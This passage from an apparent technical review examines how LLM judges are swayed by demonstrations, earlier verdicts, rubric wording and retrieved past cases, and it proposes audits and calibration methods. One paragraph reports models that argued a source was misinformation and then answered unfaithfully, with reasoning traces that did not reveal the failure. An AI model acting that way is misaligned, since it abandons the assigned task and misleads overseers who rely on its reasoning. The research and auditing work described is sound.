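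The size of this effect does not fit the base-rate calculation. For a judge with a flat prior, one accept doubles the odds of acceptance, as do three accepts and a reject, while one reject halves them. The gap between one accept and one reject should therefore be at least as large as the gap between the accept-heavy set and the balanced ones. On the full NExT-QA test set, the accept-heavy set raised acceptance by about 27 points, but the gap between one accept and one reject was only a fifth of that. The comparison is confounded because the answering model also saw the examples in these larger tests, and its answers changed with them.

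### The luck of the draw

Results in the one-example tests also varied widely with the choice of example. Across five random draws, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%, a spread of 18 points, and on MSVD-QA the spread was 14 points. Without any example, the NExT-QA figure was 55.1%, so a developer who tried only the luckiest draw would have reported a 16-point gain. The average gain over the five draws was 5.9 points, which Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from zero.

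Prompts with four examples were steadier. Apart from the accept-heavy set, they varied by only 4 points on NExT-QA and 2 on MSVD-QA.

A judge that learns from its examples should sometimes reach different verdicts when the examples change, because different examples are different evidence. Variation between draws therefore does not by itself show a failure of Bayesian reasoning. Verdicts can also change even when the acceptance rate is steady. The two balanced sets in the main test gave almost the same acceptance rate on NExT-QA, but the judge made 82 errors with one and 69 with the other, so at least 13 verdicts must have differed.

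### Longer runs of earlier verdicts

The larger experiment is *AMEL*, a 2026 study with code and data on GitHub under the username chutapp. It tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation affect the next one. Twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged 63 items. They had to say whether a code sample was ready for production, an online comment appropriate or a meal healthy. Each model judged the items in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 verdicts on other items. These earlier verdicts were all correct, and each history contained mostly accepts, mostly rejects or an even mix.

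The study asked for each judgement ten times and measured how much the share of answers matching the history's dominant verdict changed. The average change was +0.053 after mostly accepts, −0.113 after mostly rejects and −0.101 after an even mix. The overall average was −0.054, a drop of about five percentage points, or 0.17 standard deviations. The model's most common answer changed in 15% of the combinations of model, item and history.

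chutapp takes a negative score to mean a move towards No, and concludes that rejections pull harder than acceptances. The scoring rule implies the opposite. After mostly rejects, the score is the change in the share of Noes, so −0.113 means that No became less common. The study's own examples confirm this. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five harsh comments every time in a fresh conversation, but accepted them every time after ten mostly negative verdicts, and each comment received a score of −1.

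The models' token probabilities point the same way. On the code samples, GPT-4.1 Nano gave Yes an average probability of 0.13 in a fresh conversation and a higher one after either kind of lopsided history. Llama 3.2 3B started at 0.14 and also moved up. An even mix gave Nano a score of −0.30 on these samples, which is hard to read as a fall in a probability that started at 0.13. The two readings give quite different results:

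| History | Change in Yes, as chutapp reads the scores | Change in Yes, by the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accepts | +5 points | +5 points |
| Even mix | −10 points | +10 points |
| Mostly rejects | −11 points | +11 points |

If the right-hand column is correct, which seems more likely, any history of verdicts made the models more lenient, and a history of rejections made them most lenient. A Bayesian judge estimating the base rate would be least lenient after rejections.

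The average is also sensitive to missing data. About 7% of the responses contained no clear Yes or No, and these were more common in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after histories of mostly rejections (6.3%). Counting all of them in the way that most shrinks the effect reduces it from 0.17 to 0.025 standard deviations, while counting them the opposite way raises it to 0.32. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range is wide for such a small effect. It is also uncertain how much more negative histories affect verdicts than positive ones. The effect is 2.6 times as large in the project's public summary, but 1.5 times as large in a later comparison of the same items under both histories.

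### Uncertain items and longer histories

Verdicts moved more on items where a model was unsure, which does fit the Bayesian picture, whichever way we read the signs. The average score was −0.135 where the model's ten fresh answers were most divided and −0.041 where they were unanimous. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.36 and 0.15. A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, but any fixed bias towards one answer could cause such a shift, not only Bayesian updating.

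The study also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the change. Part of this correlation must be due to chance. If a model accepts an item half the time, two batches of ten answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed. Items with unanimous answers vary much less by chance.

The average shift was no larger after 50 verdicts than after five. A judge with a flat prior that had seen only accepts would give a borderline item a probability of 0.86 after five verdicts and 0.98 after 50. If only four fifths of the verdicts were accepts, the probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.79, and an increase that small might be hard to detect. Either way, the lack of any increase counts against the simplest version of the Bayesian account, in which every verdict is separate evidence about the base rate.

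However, the average may hide differences between models. Llama 3.2 3B's probability of answering Yes, read directly from the model, was 4 points higher after 50 verdicts than after five when the history was mostly rejects, and 13 points higher when it was mostly accepts. GPT-4.1 Nano showed no clear change.

chutapp also placed five rejections among 45 evenly mixed verdicts and found about the same effect whether they came at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B together ranged from −0.36 to −0.39. The study concludes that any five biased verdicts are enough to cause the full shift.

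But a comparison with the evenly mixed histories suggests that the five rejections had no visible effect of their own, so their position could hardly have mattered. On the same code samples, 50 evenly mixed verdicts gave Nano a score of −0.30 and Llama −0.45, an average of about −0.38. When 50 factual questions and answers replaced the verdicts, the scores shrank to −0.05 and −0.18. For these two models, the scores depended mainly on whether the conversation contained earlier judgements, and little on what those judgements were.

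In the last experiment, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, so that their own answers formed the history. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of No answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth position. The later items were worse, so this rise doesn't show that the models' earlier answers made them harsher. With good and bad items interleaved, there was no significant drift.

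### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Ahmad and colleagues report that only accept-heavy prompts shift the judge's verdicts, while chutapp reports a stronger effect from rejections. They disagree partly because Ahmad and colleagues compared lopsided demonstrations with balanced ones, whereas chutapp compared every history with an empty conversation.

Compared with a balanced prompt, reject-heavy prompts had little effect in either experiment. Reject-heavy demonstrations changed the video judge's acceptance rate by less than 3 points on either dataset, and reject-heavy histories changed the share of Yeses by about 1 point. The effect of accept-heavy histories depends on the disputed signs. On chutapp's reading, they raised the share of Yeses by 15 points, which would match the one-sided pattern in the video judge. By the scoring rule, they lowered it by 5 points, which would conflict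 with that pattern.

A real conflict would not be surprising, because the tasks differ so much. The video judge had a reference answer and four examples presented as a guide to its verdicts. The models in the larger study had no reference answer, and their standards, such as whether a meal is healthy, were vague. The earlier verdicts in that study also appeared as turns in a conversation, so a model might take them to be its own. A Bayesian has good reason to learn from a developer's labels but, as we saw, no reason to treat its own verdicts as new evidence. That could explain a weak response to the balance of earlier verdicts, but not a general move towards leniency.

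The effect also varies by model. In the larger study, it was about 0.34 standard deviations for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.32 for Llama 3.2 3B, but 0.17 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3 4B moved in the opposite direction from most other models. The video judge was a single small model, so its 31-point jump is a poor guide to what a stronger judge would do.

Both experiments used only Yes-or-No verdicts, but judges that give numerical scores also respond to earlier scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that including an answer's previous score in the prompt pulled the new score towards it in seven of eight models. An answer's own earlier score can be evidence of its quality, so some movement would be reasonable if the judge had grounds to trust whoever gave that score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines scoring bias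 more broadly, as any difference in scores caused by such changes to the prompt.

### Do more demonstrations help?

Using more demonstrations should reduce the risk of a lopsided set if the developer draws them at random. If half of all answers deserve acceptance, the chance that at least three quarters of the examples are accepts falls from 31% with four examples to about 4% with 16. More demonstrations do not help if the source is unrepresentative, as it may be when a system fills the prompt by retrieving past decisions similar to the new case.

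Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of large numbers of examples, *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* They had GPT-4o rate another model's answers to school mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half of its ratings changed on a second run. The ratings became more consistent as they added up to 512 rated examples, although the improvement levelled off at 256. Adding problems and answers without ratings had almost no effect.

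The rated examples came from GPT-4o itself, so they contained no outside evidence about what a good answer is. They could make the ratings more consistent by showing which scores are usual, but a judge that gave every answer a 9 would also be consistent, without being accurate. Song and colleagues also report that explanations were better with more examples, but GPT-4o made that comparison. They did not check the ratings against human verdicts or the problems' known solutions, so the study does not show that the judge became more accurate.

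In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can replace one of three human annotators. A model passes if the swap does not increase disagreement on the panel by more than a tenth, after allowing for sampling error. They tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, for a total of 201 model-dataset pairs. Models passed in 35.3% of the pairs with five examples in the prompt and in 37.3% with none, so on average the examples did not help.

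The average combines very different results for different models. With five examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate rose from 65% to 80% of its datasets, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 41% to 29%. Pass rates also don't count improvements that fall short of the threshold. On a text dataset called Loneliness, the five examples raised the panel's agreement whichever of the 11 models was on it. With GPT-5.6 Terra, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect. But human annotators alone reached 0.90, so every model still failed. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between responses, the examples lowered agreement for eight of the 11 models.

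Human agreement on MultiPref was only 0.28, so another person might well have given a different label. A Bayesian judge would therefore learn less from each label there than on Loneliness, where people apply a shared standard consistently. This could explain the contrast between the two datasets, but Omar and colleagues did not test it, and other datasets with high agreement showed smaller gains.

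They also varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases the results changed little after the first three to five, and only four models' outcomes switched between pass and fail beyond five examples. The main exceptions were a dataset on irony, where results were more sensitive to the number of examples, and one on the quality of synthetic speech, where two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen. The early plateau could come from a Bayesian judge whose prior already covers most of the standard, so that a few examples settle the rest. It is equally compatible with a judge that takes the format from the first few examples and ignores the others, because the experiment changed the number of examples but not their labels.

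## Why do some judges ignore what they are shown, or move away from it?

Some judges barely change their verdicts when the prompt changes, even when the change should matter. Alloula and colleagues studied this in 13 models that judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Ten were general models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were trained specifically to classify safety. The researchers varied two parts of the prompt: the background information about a request and the definition of "unsafe".

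### Background information

One dataset contained 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, near the end of many of the judges' training data. Annotators wrote a short explanation of each new term. Adding these explanations raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations of unrelated terms did little harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew the regional terms.

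Verdicts changed about twice as often on the English requests as on the multilingual ones, and more often when a request contained rare words. The rare-word result fits the Bayesian account, since a model should have a weaker prior about a term that was rare in its training data. But counting changed verdicts is a poor way to measure updating. The explanations never altered the correct verdict, so a judge that was already right should have kept its answer. The judges that changed the most verdicts after a relevant explanation also tended to change the most after an irrelevant one, which suggests that some of the changes came from instability rather than learning.

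### Changed definitions

The standard policy covered five topics, including self-harm, sexual content and misinformation, and treated neutral information about them as safe. One altered version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of the five topics unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On the multilingual requests, judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed about 5%.

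Removing the definition changed accuracy by at most about 0.02. A developer who tested a judge only with the standard policy would therefore see the usual agreement with human labels but could not tell whether the definition had any effect.

Alloula and colleagues attribute this to a sharp prior, meaning that safety training gives a judge such strong expectations about which requests are "unsafe" that a paragraph of instructions is too little evidence to overturn them. The judges may instead be bad at following instructions of this kind.

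### A sharp prior or a failure to follow instructions?

Two further experiments favour the sharp prior. In one, the prompt defined only mentions of ball sports as unsafe. Most judges classified more than 95% of the test texts correctly, so they could follow an unfamiliar rule. The other experiment kept the altered safety policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, and removed every mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as they had with the safety wording.

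The label could matter so much because it changes the odds the judge starts from. Suppose a judge puts the odds at 99 to 1 that "unsafe" refers to the standard it learned in training rather than the written one, and the prompt is 20 times as likely if the developer wants the written standard as if they want the trained one. The odds fall to 99 to 20, so the trained standard still has a probability of 0.83. With "category 1" there is no trained standard to prefer, so the judge starts at even odds and the same definition gives the written standard a probability of 0.95. A judge that could not apply the definition would fail with both labels.

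Some of the improvement in the relabelling experiment may have come from clearer wording, though. In the safety version, the judge had to decide how severe the content was and then apply a rule about severity, while the category version spelled out, topic by topic, which content belonged in which category. The two versions of the standard policy gave similar accuracy, but this doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because judges did just as well with no policy at all. Changed verdicts were also not always correct. Under the altered policies, accuracy was higher with categories in eight of ten comparisons, but in one it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about chance.

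A judge's probabilities would distinguish the explanations better than its verdicts do. In the calculation above, the definition lowers the probability of the trained standard from 0.99 to 0.83, which is not enough to change the verdict. A judge that ignored the definition would give the same verdict, but its probability would stay at 0.99. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, such as a set of examples labelled under the new policy, would move the odds of the trained standard to 99 to 400 and reverse the verdict.

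Even if the sharp prior is the right explanation, most judges shouldn't have it. Developers who write a definition nearly always mean it, so the definition should count for far more than 20 to 1. The prior is partly justified in models built only for safety classification, because attackers write instructions too, and developers may have trained these models to resist them.

A third possibility is that a model registers the instruction but does a different task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models that had to stay faithful to a source document. In 65% of its reasoning traces on what the paper calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically showed no sign of it, so a trace with no such sign doesn't prove that the model did the assigned task.

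Something similar may have happened under the ball-sports rule. When Alloula and colleagues applied it to the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sport, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, still labelled 15–45% of them unsafe. More evidence about the developer's wishes would not help if the model already represents those wishes correctly but its training makes a different answer more likely.

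### Past cases beside a written policy

Organisations that decide refunds or insurance claims often keep records of past decisions, and a system can retrieve similar cases and add them to a judge's prompt. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the facts and the decisions in such records separately in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*.

In one of their examples, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out about ten minutes into a shower. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. With no past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund three times out of six. The researchers then added three past cases that were near-copies of the request with weaker claims, such as a shower head that sprays a little to one side. The model denied the refund all six times when these cases were marked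 DENY and approved it all six times when they were marked APPROVE.

The full test used 65 close calls under nine public policies. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of them with no past cases, and the following shares with three:

| Recorded decisions | Facts favour approval | Facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| All APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the past decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 39.1 percentage points on average. Some influence is reasonable, because past decisions can show how an organisation reads its own rules, and the policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests that human annotators examined. But the prompt included an instruction to decide by the written criteria. Adding a warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39.0 to 21.8 points, while a direct instruction not to rely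 on them reduced it only to 29.1.

DeepSeek seems to have treated a recorded decision as evidence mainly about requests that closely resemble the recorded case. When Yao and colleagues used near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the labels fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, which they could not distinguish from zero. A judge that just learned a base rate from the decisions would not show this drop. The flat-prior judge would put a borderline request at 0.80 after three approvals and 0.20 after three denials, whatever the past cases were about.

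### Cases without decisions

With the decisions removed, DeepSeek's rulings on the hot-water request were the opposite of what its neighbours might suggest. It approved the request six times out of six next to weak claims and never next to strong ones, such as a winter stay with no hot water at all. Across all 65 requests, the approval rate was about 24 points lower next to strong claims than next to weak ones.

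Six other models also showed this contrast effect. The researchers tested each with two sets of past cases. The original set could differ from the request in any respect, while the second differed only on the rule that made the request a close call. The table gives the change in approvals, in percentage points, for the original set and then the second:

| Model | APPROVE instead of DENY labels | Strong instead of weak claims, no labels |
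|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

Yao and colleagues detected no positive effect of the labels on Opus, Terra or Sol. But strong claims lowered approvals in all six models, by 13 to 41 points.

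Researchers who study search engines had already found a similar effect, called threshold priming. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four models score batches of passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a query. The batches began with either highly relevant or irrelevant passages, and all ended with the same passages, which deserved a 2. The models usually scored these last passages lower when the batch began with relevant ones. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o's average was 0.88 after four relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. The prompt defined every score, so the earlier passages should have made no difference. In the longest batches, however, Llama 2 70B gave slightly higher scores after relevant passages.

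A follow-up study, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), weakened the effect by giving models a personality in the prompt. The best personality differed between models, and the study did not measure accuracy. Earlier verdicts in a conversation can also produce contrast. *AMEL* (S. A. Temkit) found this for items whose correct verdict differed from that of most earlier items.

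### Could a Bayesian judge do this?

If the written policy fixes the standard, an unlabelled case gives no evidence about where the organisation draws the line. A Bayesian judge would then give the hot-water request the same probability whatever unlabelled cases surrounded it.

Other cases become relevant if the standard is relative. Suppose the judge believes that the company refunds the worse half of all complaints. It doesn't know whether complaints are mostly serious, with 80% of them worse than the hot-water problem, or mostly trivial, with only 20% worse. It considers the two equally likely. The guest deserves a refund only if complaints are mostly trivial. Three serious cases are (0.8/0.2)³ = 64 times as likely if complaints are mostly serious, so seeing them lowers the probability that the guest deserves a refund from 0.50 to 0.015. Three trivial cases raise it to 0.985. These probabilities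 fit DeepSeek's verdicts on the hot-water request well.

Assuming a quota can therefore produce the contrast effect, and relative standards are normal in some kinds of judging, such as grading on a curve. But a quota is a poor assumption for refunds under a written policy, because the judge was told to use the written criteria, and near-copies of one request are not a random sample of complaints. If a judge is inferring a quota, the effect should disappear when the judge is told that the cases were chosen for their similarity or that there is no limit on approvals.

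A judge might also assume decisions for cases shown without them. If it takes the strong claims to be typical of those the company approves, it should conclude that the company approves only strong claims, as in the earlier calculation for strong sampling. The labelled cases partly test this explanation. Three strong claims marked APPROVE lowered DeepSeek's approvals from 51.5% to 40.0%. This fits the explanation, because approving a strong claim can be evidence against approving a weaker one if the approved cases are a representative sample. Without that assumption, it can't be under a fixed cut-off. By the same reasoning, weak claims marked DENY should raise approvals, because they suggest that the company denies only weak claims. Approvals instead fell to 32.1%, so the explanation would need a second effect, perhaps copying the decisions of similar cases, that outweighs the first.

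Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong claims may draw attention to what the request lacks, or they may raise the standard for approval. DeepSeek's stated reasons fit both. The model described the hot water as an amenity that did not function when the request appeared next to weak claims, and called the same problem a minor inconvenience when it appeared next to strong ones. Both phrases are vague, and people also interpret vague words by comparison. But a guest's right to a refund should not depend on which other complaints a search returns.

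The contrast effect could follow from good prediction. Chen, Liu and colleagues based their experiment on a 2013 study by Falk Scholer and colleagues, which found threshold priming in human relevance assessors. A model that had learned to predict human verdicts accurately would reproduce this priming. By the log-loss argument, training would reward the model for this, even though it would make the model a worse judge.

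The effect made verdicts worse, measured by agreement with the human annotators, who read only the written policy. Without past cases, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with them on 94.9% of requests, and every kind of unlabelled case lowered that agreement. Agreement also fell, by 15.4 points for Sol and 19.7 for Claude Opus 5.5, when a keyword search supplied past cases labelled with the decisions the policy called for.

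### Small and large models

Yao and colleagues tested two model families, and in both, the smallest model followed the labels and the largest did not. This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues' flipped-label results, in which only large models followed labels that conflicted with their usual meanings.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, help explain the older result. They gave Qwen3 models prompts with 12 demonstrations, once with ordinary word labels and once with the same labels swapped. Comparing the two separates the log-odds of an answer into a part due to the demonstrations and a part due to the meanings of the words. The parts add together when the labels are ordinary and oppose each other when they are swapped. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the 8-billion-parameter model, the part due to demonstrations grew from 1.1 to 3.9 nats, and the part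 due to meaning from 1.1 to 2.9.

In Bayesian terms, the larger models had stronger priors about what labels mean, as Wei and colleagues had supposed, but they gave the demonstrations even more weight. This counts against the idea that large models follow flipped labels because their priors are weaker. In the 4-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning multiplied both the prior and the weight on the demonstrations by about 2.5, leaving their ratio almost unchanged. It therefore mainly made the model more confident, rather than strengthening its prior relative to the evidence.

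Results from a somewhat larger tuned model fit this near balance. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, eight demonstrations with flipped labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews from 92.5% to 47.4%, so about half of its answers followed the flipped rule. The paper's override rate of exactly zero doesn't contradict this, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

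The two sets of results probably differ because the prompts do. In a flipped-label test, the demonstrations are the main evidence about which rule to use. The refund prompts contained a written policy and an instruction to apply it, and a capable model has good reason to give those more weight than a few recorded decisions. Unlabelled cases changed the larger models' verdicts by up to 41 points, so resistance to changing those verdicts can't be the main reason, even though the requests were selected as close calls for DeepSeek and may have been easy for the larger models.

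### Which parts of the prompt should count?

Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts depend on the examples in its prompt, but a developer who only swapped the labels could miss this because the average approval rate would stay the same. Replacing weak claims with strong ones would lower that rate by 19 to 40 points. Swapping the labels also changed approvals for individual requests. With the second set of cases, changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

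A model should resist its prompt only when the prompt doesn't determine the right answer. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow prompts they should resist, using 3,500 questions whose demonstrations followed a false scientific or historical rule. The wording hinted that the rule was, for example, someone's personal theory, and the question asked for the real answer. Of the answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's matched the facts, compared with only 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In the Qwen3 family, the largest model tested was much better than the smallest at ordinary in-context learning but slightly worse at resisting the false rules. Existing methods for strengthening in-context learning reduced accuracy on these questions by up to 15 points.

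A judge therefore has to work out the purpose of each part of its prompt. A safety definition should govern the verdict, but when given new definitions, the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested changed only about a third as many verdicts as those definitions required. Undecided complaints from other guests should not affect a refund decision, but they changed the verdicts of every model that Yao and colleagues tested.

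## What should be checked and corrected before a judge is trusted?

A developer can find most of the faults described so far without human labels, by changing one part of the prompt and rerunning the judge on the same items. The results need to be compared with a baseline from repeated runs of the unchanged prompt, because a judge sometimes gives different verdicts on an identical prompt.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) included this baseline in a test of 25 judges. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under each of two instructions that differed only in wording. The researchers compared how often a judge's verdicts agreed across the two wordings with how often they agreed on identical prompts. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5.

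Subtracting one rate from the other can mislead when a judge is noisy. A judge that agrees with itself on 98% of identical prompts and 90% of reworded ones loses 8 points. A judge that manages only 75% and 72% loses 3 points and looks steadier, although it is less reliable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference when self-agreement is below 90%, and the same rule makes sense for the other tests in this table:

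| Fault | Test | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts depend on the order of demonstrations | Shuffle the demonstrations | Average over several orders | One call per order |
| Verdicts depend on which demonstrations appear | Draw new sets from the same pool | Report the mean and spread over draws | One full run per draw |
| Verdicts follow the label balance | Compare accept-heavy and reject-heavy sets | Balance the labels and adjust the cut-off | Some human labels |
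| Earlier verdicts carry over | Judge each item alone and in a running conversation | Use a fresh context for each item | Usually none |
| Unlabelled cases shift the standard | Swap in cases with stronger or weaker facts | Leave the cases out | Any useful precedent |
| The judge ignores the rubric | Alter the rubric so that known verdicts should change | Rename the categories or change the judge | A second answer key |

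### Order and choice of demonstrations

If the order of the demonstrations carries no information, a developer can run the judge under several orders and average the probabilities of Yes. This removes the loss due to ordering described earlier, whether or not the judge is Bayesian.

Four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways, but four rotations of the list are a reasonable start because they put each demonstration last once. Averaging over the rotations removes only the part of the error that varies with order. It does not remove any bias that comes from having three accepts among the four demonstrations.

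Retrieved cases are harder to shuffle, since their order may reflect their relevance. Chlon and colleagues allow shuffles that roughly preserve the retrieval ranking. They present their results on ordinary tasks as evidence of better probabilities and do not claim large gains in accuracy.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of a pair of answers is better than comparing its final verdicts. A common precaution is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that such ties cause many contradictions, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. It tested two alternatives, adding up the probabilities from both orders and keeping the verdict from the order whose text is more predictable to the model. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the framework reduced the rate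 of contradictions from 15.2% to 4.4% and improved agreement with human-checked preferences. Because the experiment concerns the order of the answers, it is only indirect evidence about demonstrations.

Averaging over orders does not help if the demonstrations are unusual. Ahmad and colleagues recommend reporting a mean and standard deviation over at least four random draws. In their NExT-QA tests with one example in the prompt, the standard deviation was 6.8 points, so the mean of five draws has a 95% interval of about ±8.5 points. If results vary that much and follow a bell curve, a developer who keeps the best of five draws should expect it to score about 8 points above the average by luck alone. The answers being judged should also stay the same across draws, which they did not in these tests.

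### Label balance

Balancing the demonstrations takes almost no effort and removes an obvious cause of leniency. Ahmad and colleagues suggest contextual or batch calibration for any bias that remains, but they did not test either.

Contextual calibration comes from Zhao and colleagues' work on label bias. The developer replaces the item with an empty input such as "N/A" and treats any preference between the labels as bias from the rest of the prompt:

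corrected log-odds = log-odds for the item − log-odds for "N/A"

If the prompt with three Yeses and a No gives the empty item a 0.67 probability of Yes, the correction subtracts 0.69 from every item's log-odds. This lowers the kite item's probability of Yes from 0.54 to 0.37.

Empty inputs are hard to find for a judge, though. "N/A" is a wrong answer to the question of what the boy is holding, so a good judge might give it a 0.10 probability of Yes. Correcting for that as if it were bias would raise a borderline answer's probability of Yes from 0.50 to 0.90.

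Batch calibration avoids this problem by using the average over a batch of real items instead of "N/A". But it treats a general preference for one label as bias, even when most items deserve that label. If 90% of the answers are acceptable, the correction will push the judge towards rejecting good ones, so it is unsuitable for measuring the share of acceptable answers. A safer method is to have people label some of the items and choose the cut-off at which the judge accepts as many of those items as people do.

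The NExT-QA counts suggest that the cut-off is the right thing to adjust. People accepted 113 of the 200 answers and rejected 87. With balanced set A, the judge made 40 false accepts and 42 false rejects, so its sensitivity was 71/113 and its specificity 47/87. The same calculation for all four sets gives:

| Demonstrations | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, set A | 0.628 | 0.540 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
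| Balanced, set B | 0.681 | 0.621 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Reject-heavy | 0.735 | 0.621 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Accept-heavy | 0.938 | 0.241 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

Youden's index, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality and 1 for a perfect judge. From balanced set A to the accept-heavy set, sensitivity rose by 0.31 and specificity fell by 0.30, so J hardly changed. The judge accepted more good and bad answers but was about as good at telling them apart.

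The accept-heavy set has a lower J than set B and the reject-heavy set, but this doesn't necessarily mean that its demonstrations made the judge worse, because J also falls when the cut-off moves to an extreme. The last column adjusts for this by assuming that the judge's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad answers, and gives the distance between their centres in standard deviations. By that measure, the accept-heavy set is similar to set B and the reject-heavy set, while set A differs from all three. With only 200 answers, much of the variation could be chance.

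### Earlier items and retrieved cases

Temkit Sid-Ali's *AMEL* recommends a fresh context for each item, which prevents carry-over because earlier verdicts are not in the text. Developers often judge many items in one conversation to save tokens, but this can use more of them. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each of 50 items takes 200. Separate contexts need 60,000 input tokens. A running conversation that resends its history at every turn needs 305,000, so it costs more unless the provider discounts repeated text enough.

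If the items have to be judged in the same conversation, Temkit Sid-Ali suggests alternating between those likely to be accepted and those likely to be rejected. Developers generally don't know in advance which items are which, so in practice this means using a random order.

For retrieved cases, the audit should vary the recorded decisions and the facts separately, as Yao and colleagues did. Cases shown without their decisions still changed verdicts, so hiding the decisions is not enough, and warnings in the prompt only reduced the decisions' influence. The safest remedy is to leave the cases out unless human labels show that they improve the verdicts.

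The audit should include clear cases as well as close ones. Without past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leaned strongly towards approval or denial on 41 of the 65 requests. Changing the decisions recorded in the past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 41.5 points on those 41 requests and by 35.1 points on the other 24. The developer should also count changes on individual requests, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

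### Altered rubrics

A judge whose verdicts don't depend on its rubric will pass any test that only rewords the rubric. The developer also needs a test that changes the rubric's meaning. For example, the developer could change the video judge's prompt to say that only exact matches count. The verdict on "a toy on a string" should then change from Yes to No, while the verdict on "a kite" should stay Yes.

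This test measures how many of the verdicts that should change do, and how many change when they should not. Alloula and colleagues' safety judges often failed to change verdicts that should have changed, but did better once the prompt used neutral category names. If renaming the categories doesn't help, the developer needs a different judge. Most of the effort in running the test goes into working out the right verdicts under the altered rubric.

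### Correcting the reported acceptance rate

These tests show whether a judge is stable and follows its instructions, but not whether its verdicts are right. With some human labels, a developer can estimate the judge's error rates and correct its overall acceptance rate, even if many individual verdicts are wrong. If θ is the true share of acceptable answers, the judge's expected acceptance rate is

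p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. With the accept-heavy demonstrations, the video judge accepted 86% of the answers, and its own error rates turn this back into the human figure:

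(0.860 + 0.241 − 1) / 0.179 = 0.565

The match is automatic here because the error rates and the acceptance rate come from the same 200 answers. In practice, a developer would measure the error rates on labelled answers and apply them to new answers.

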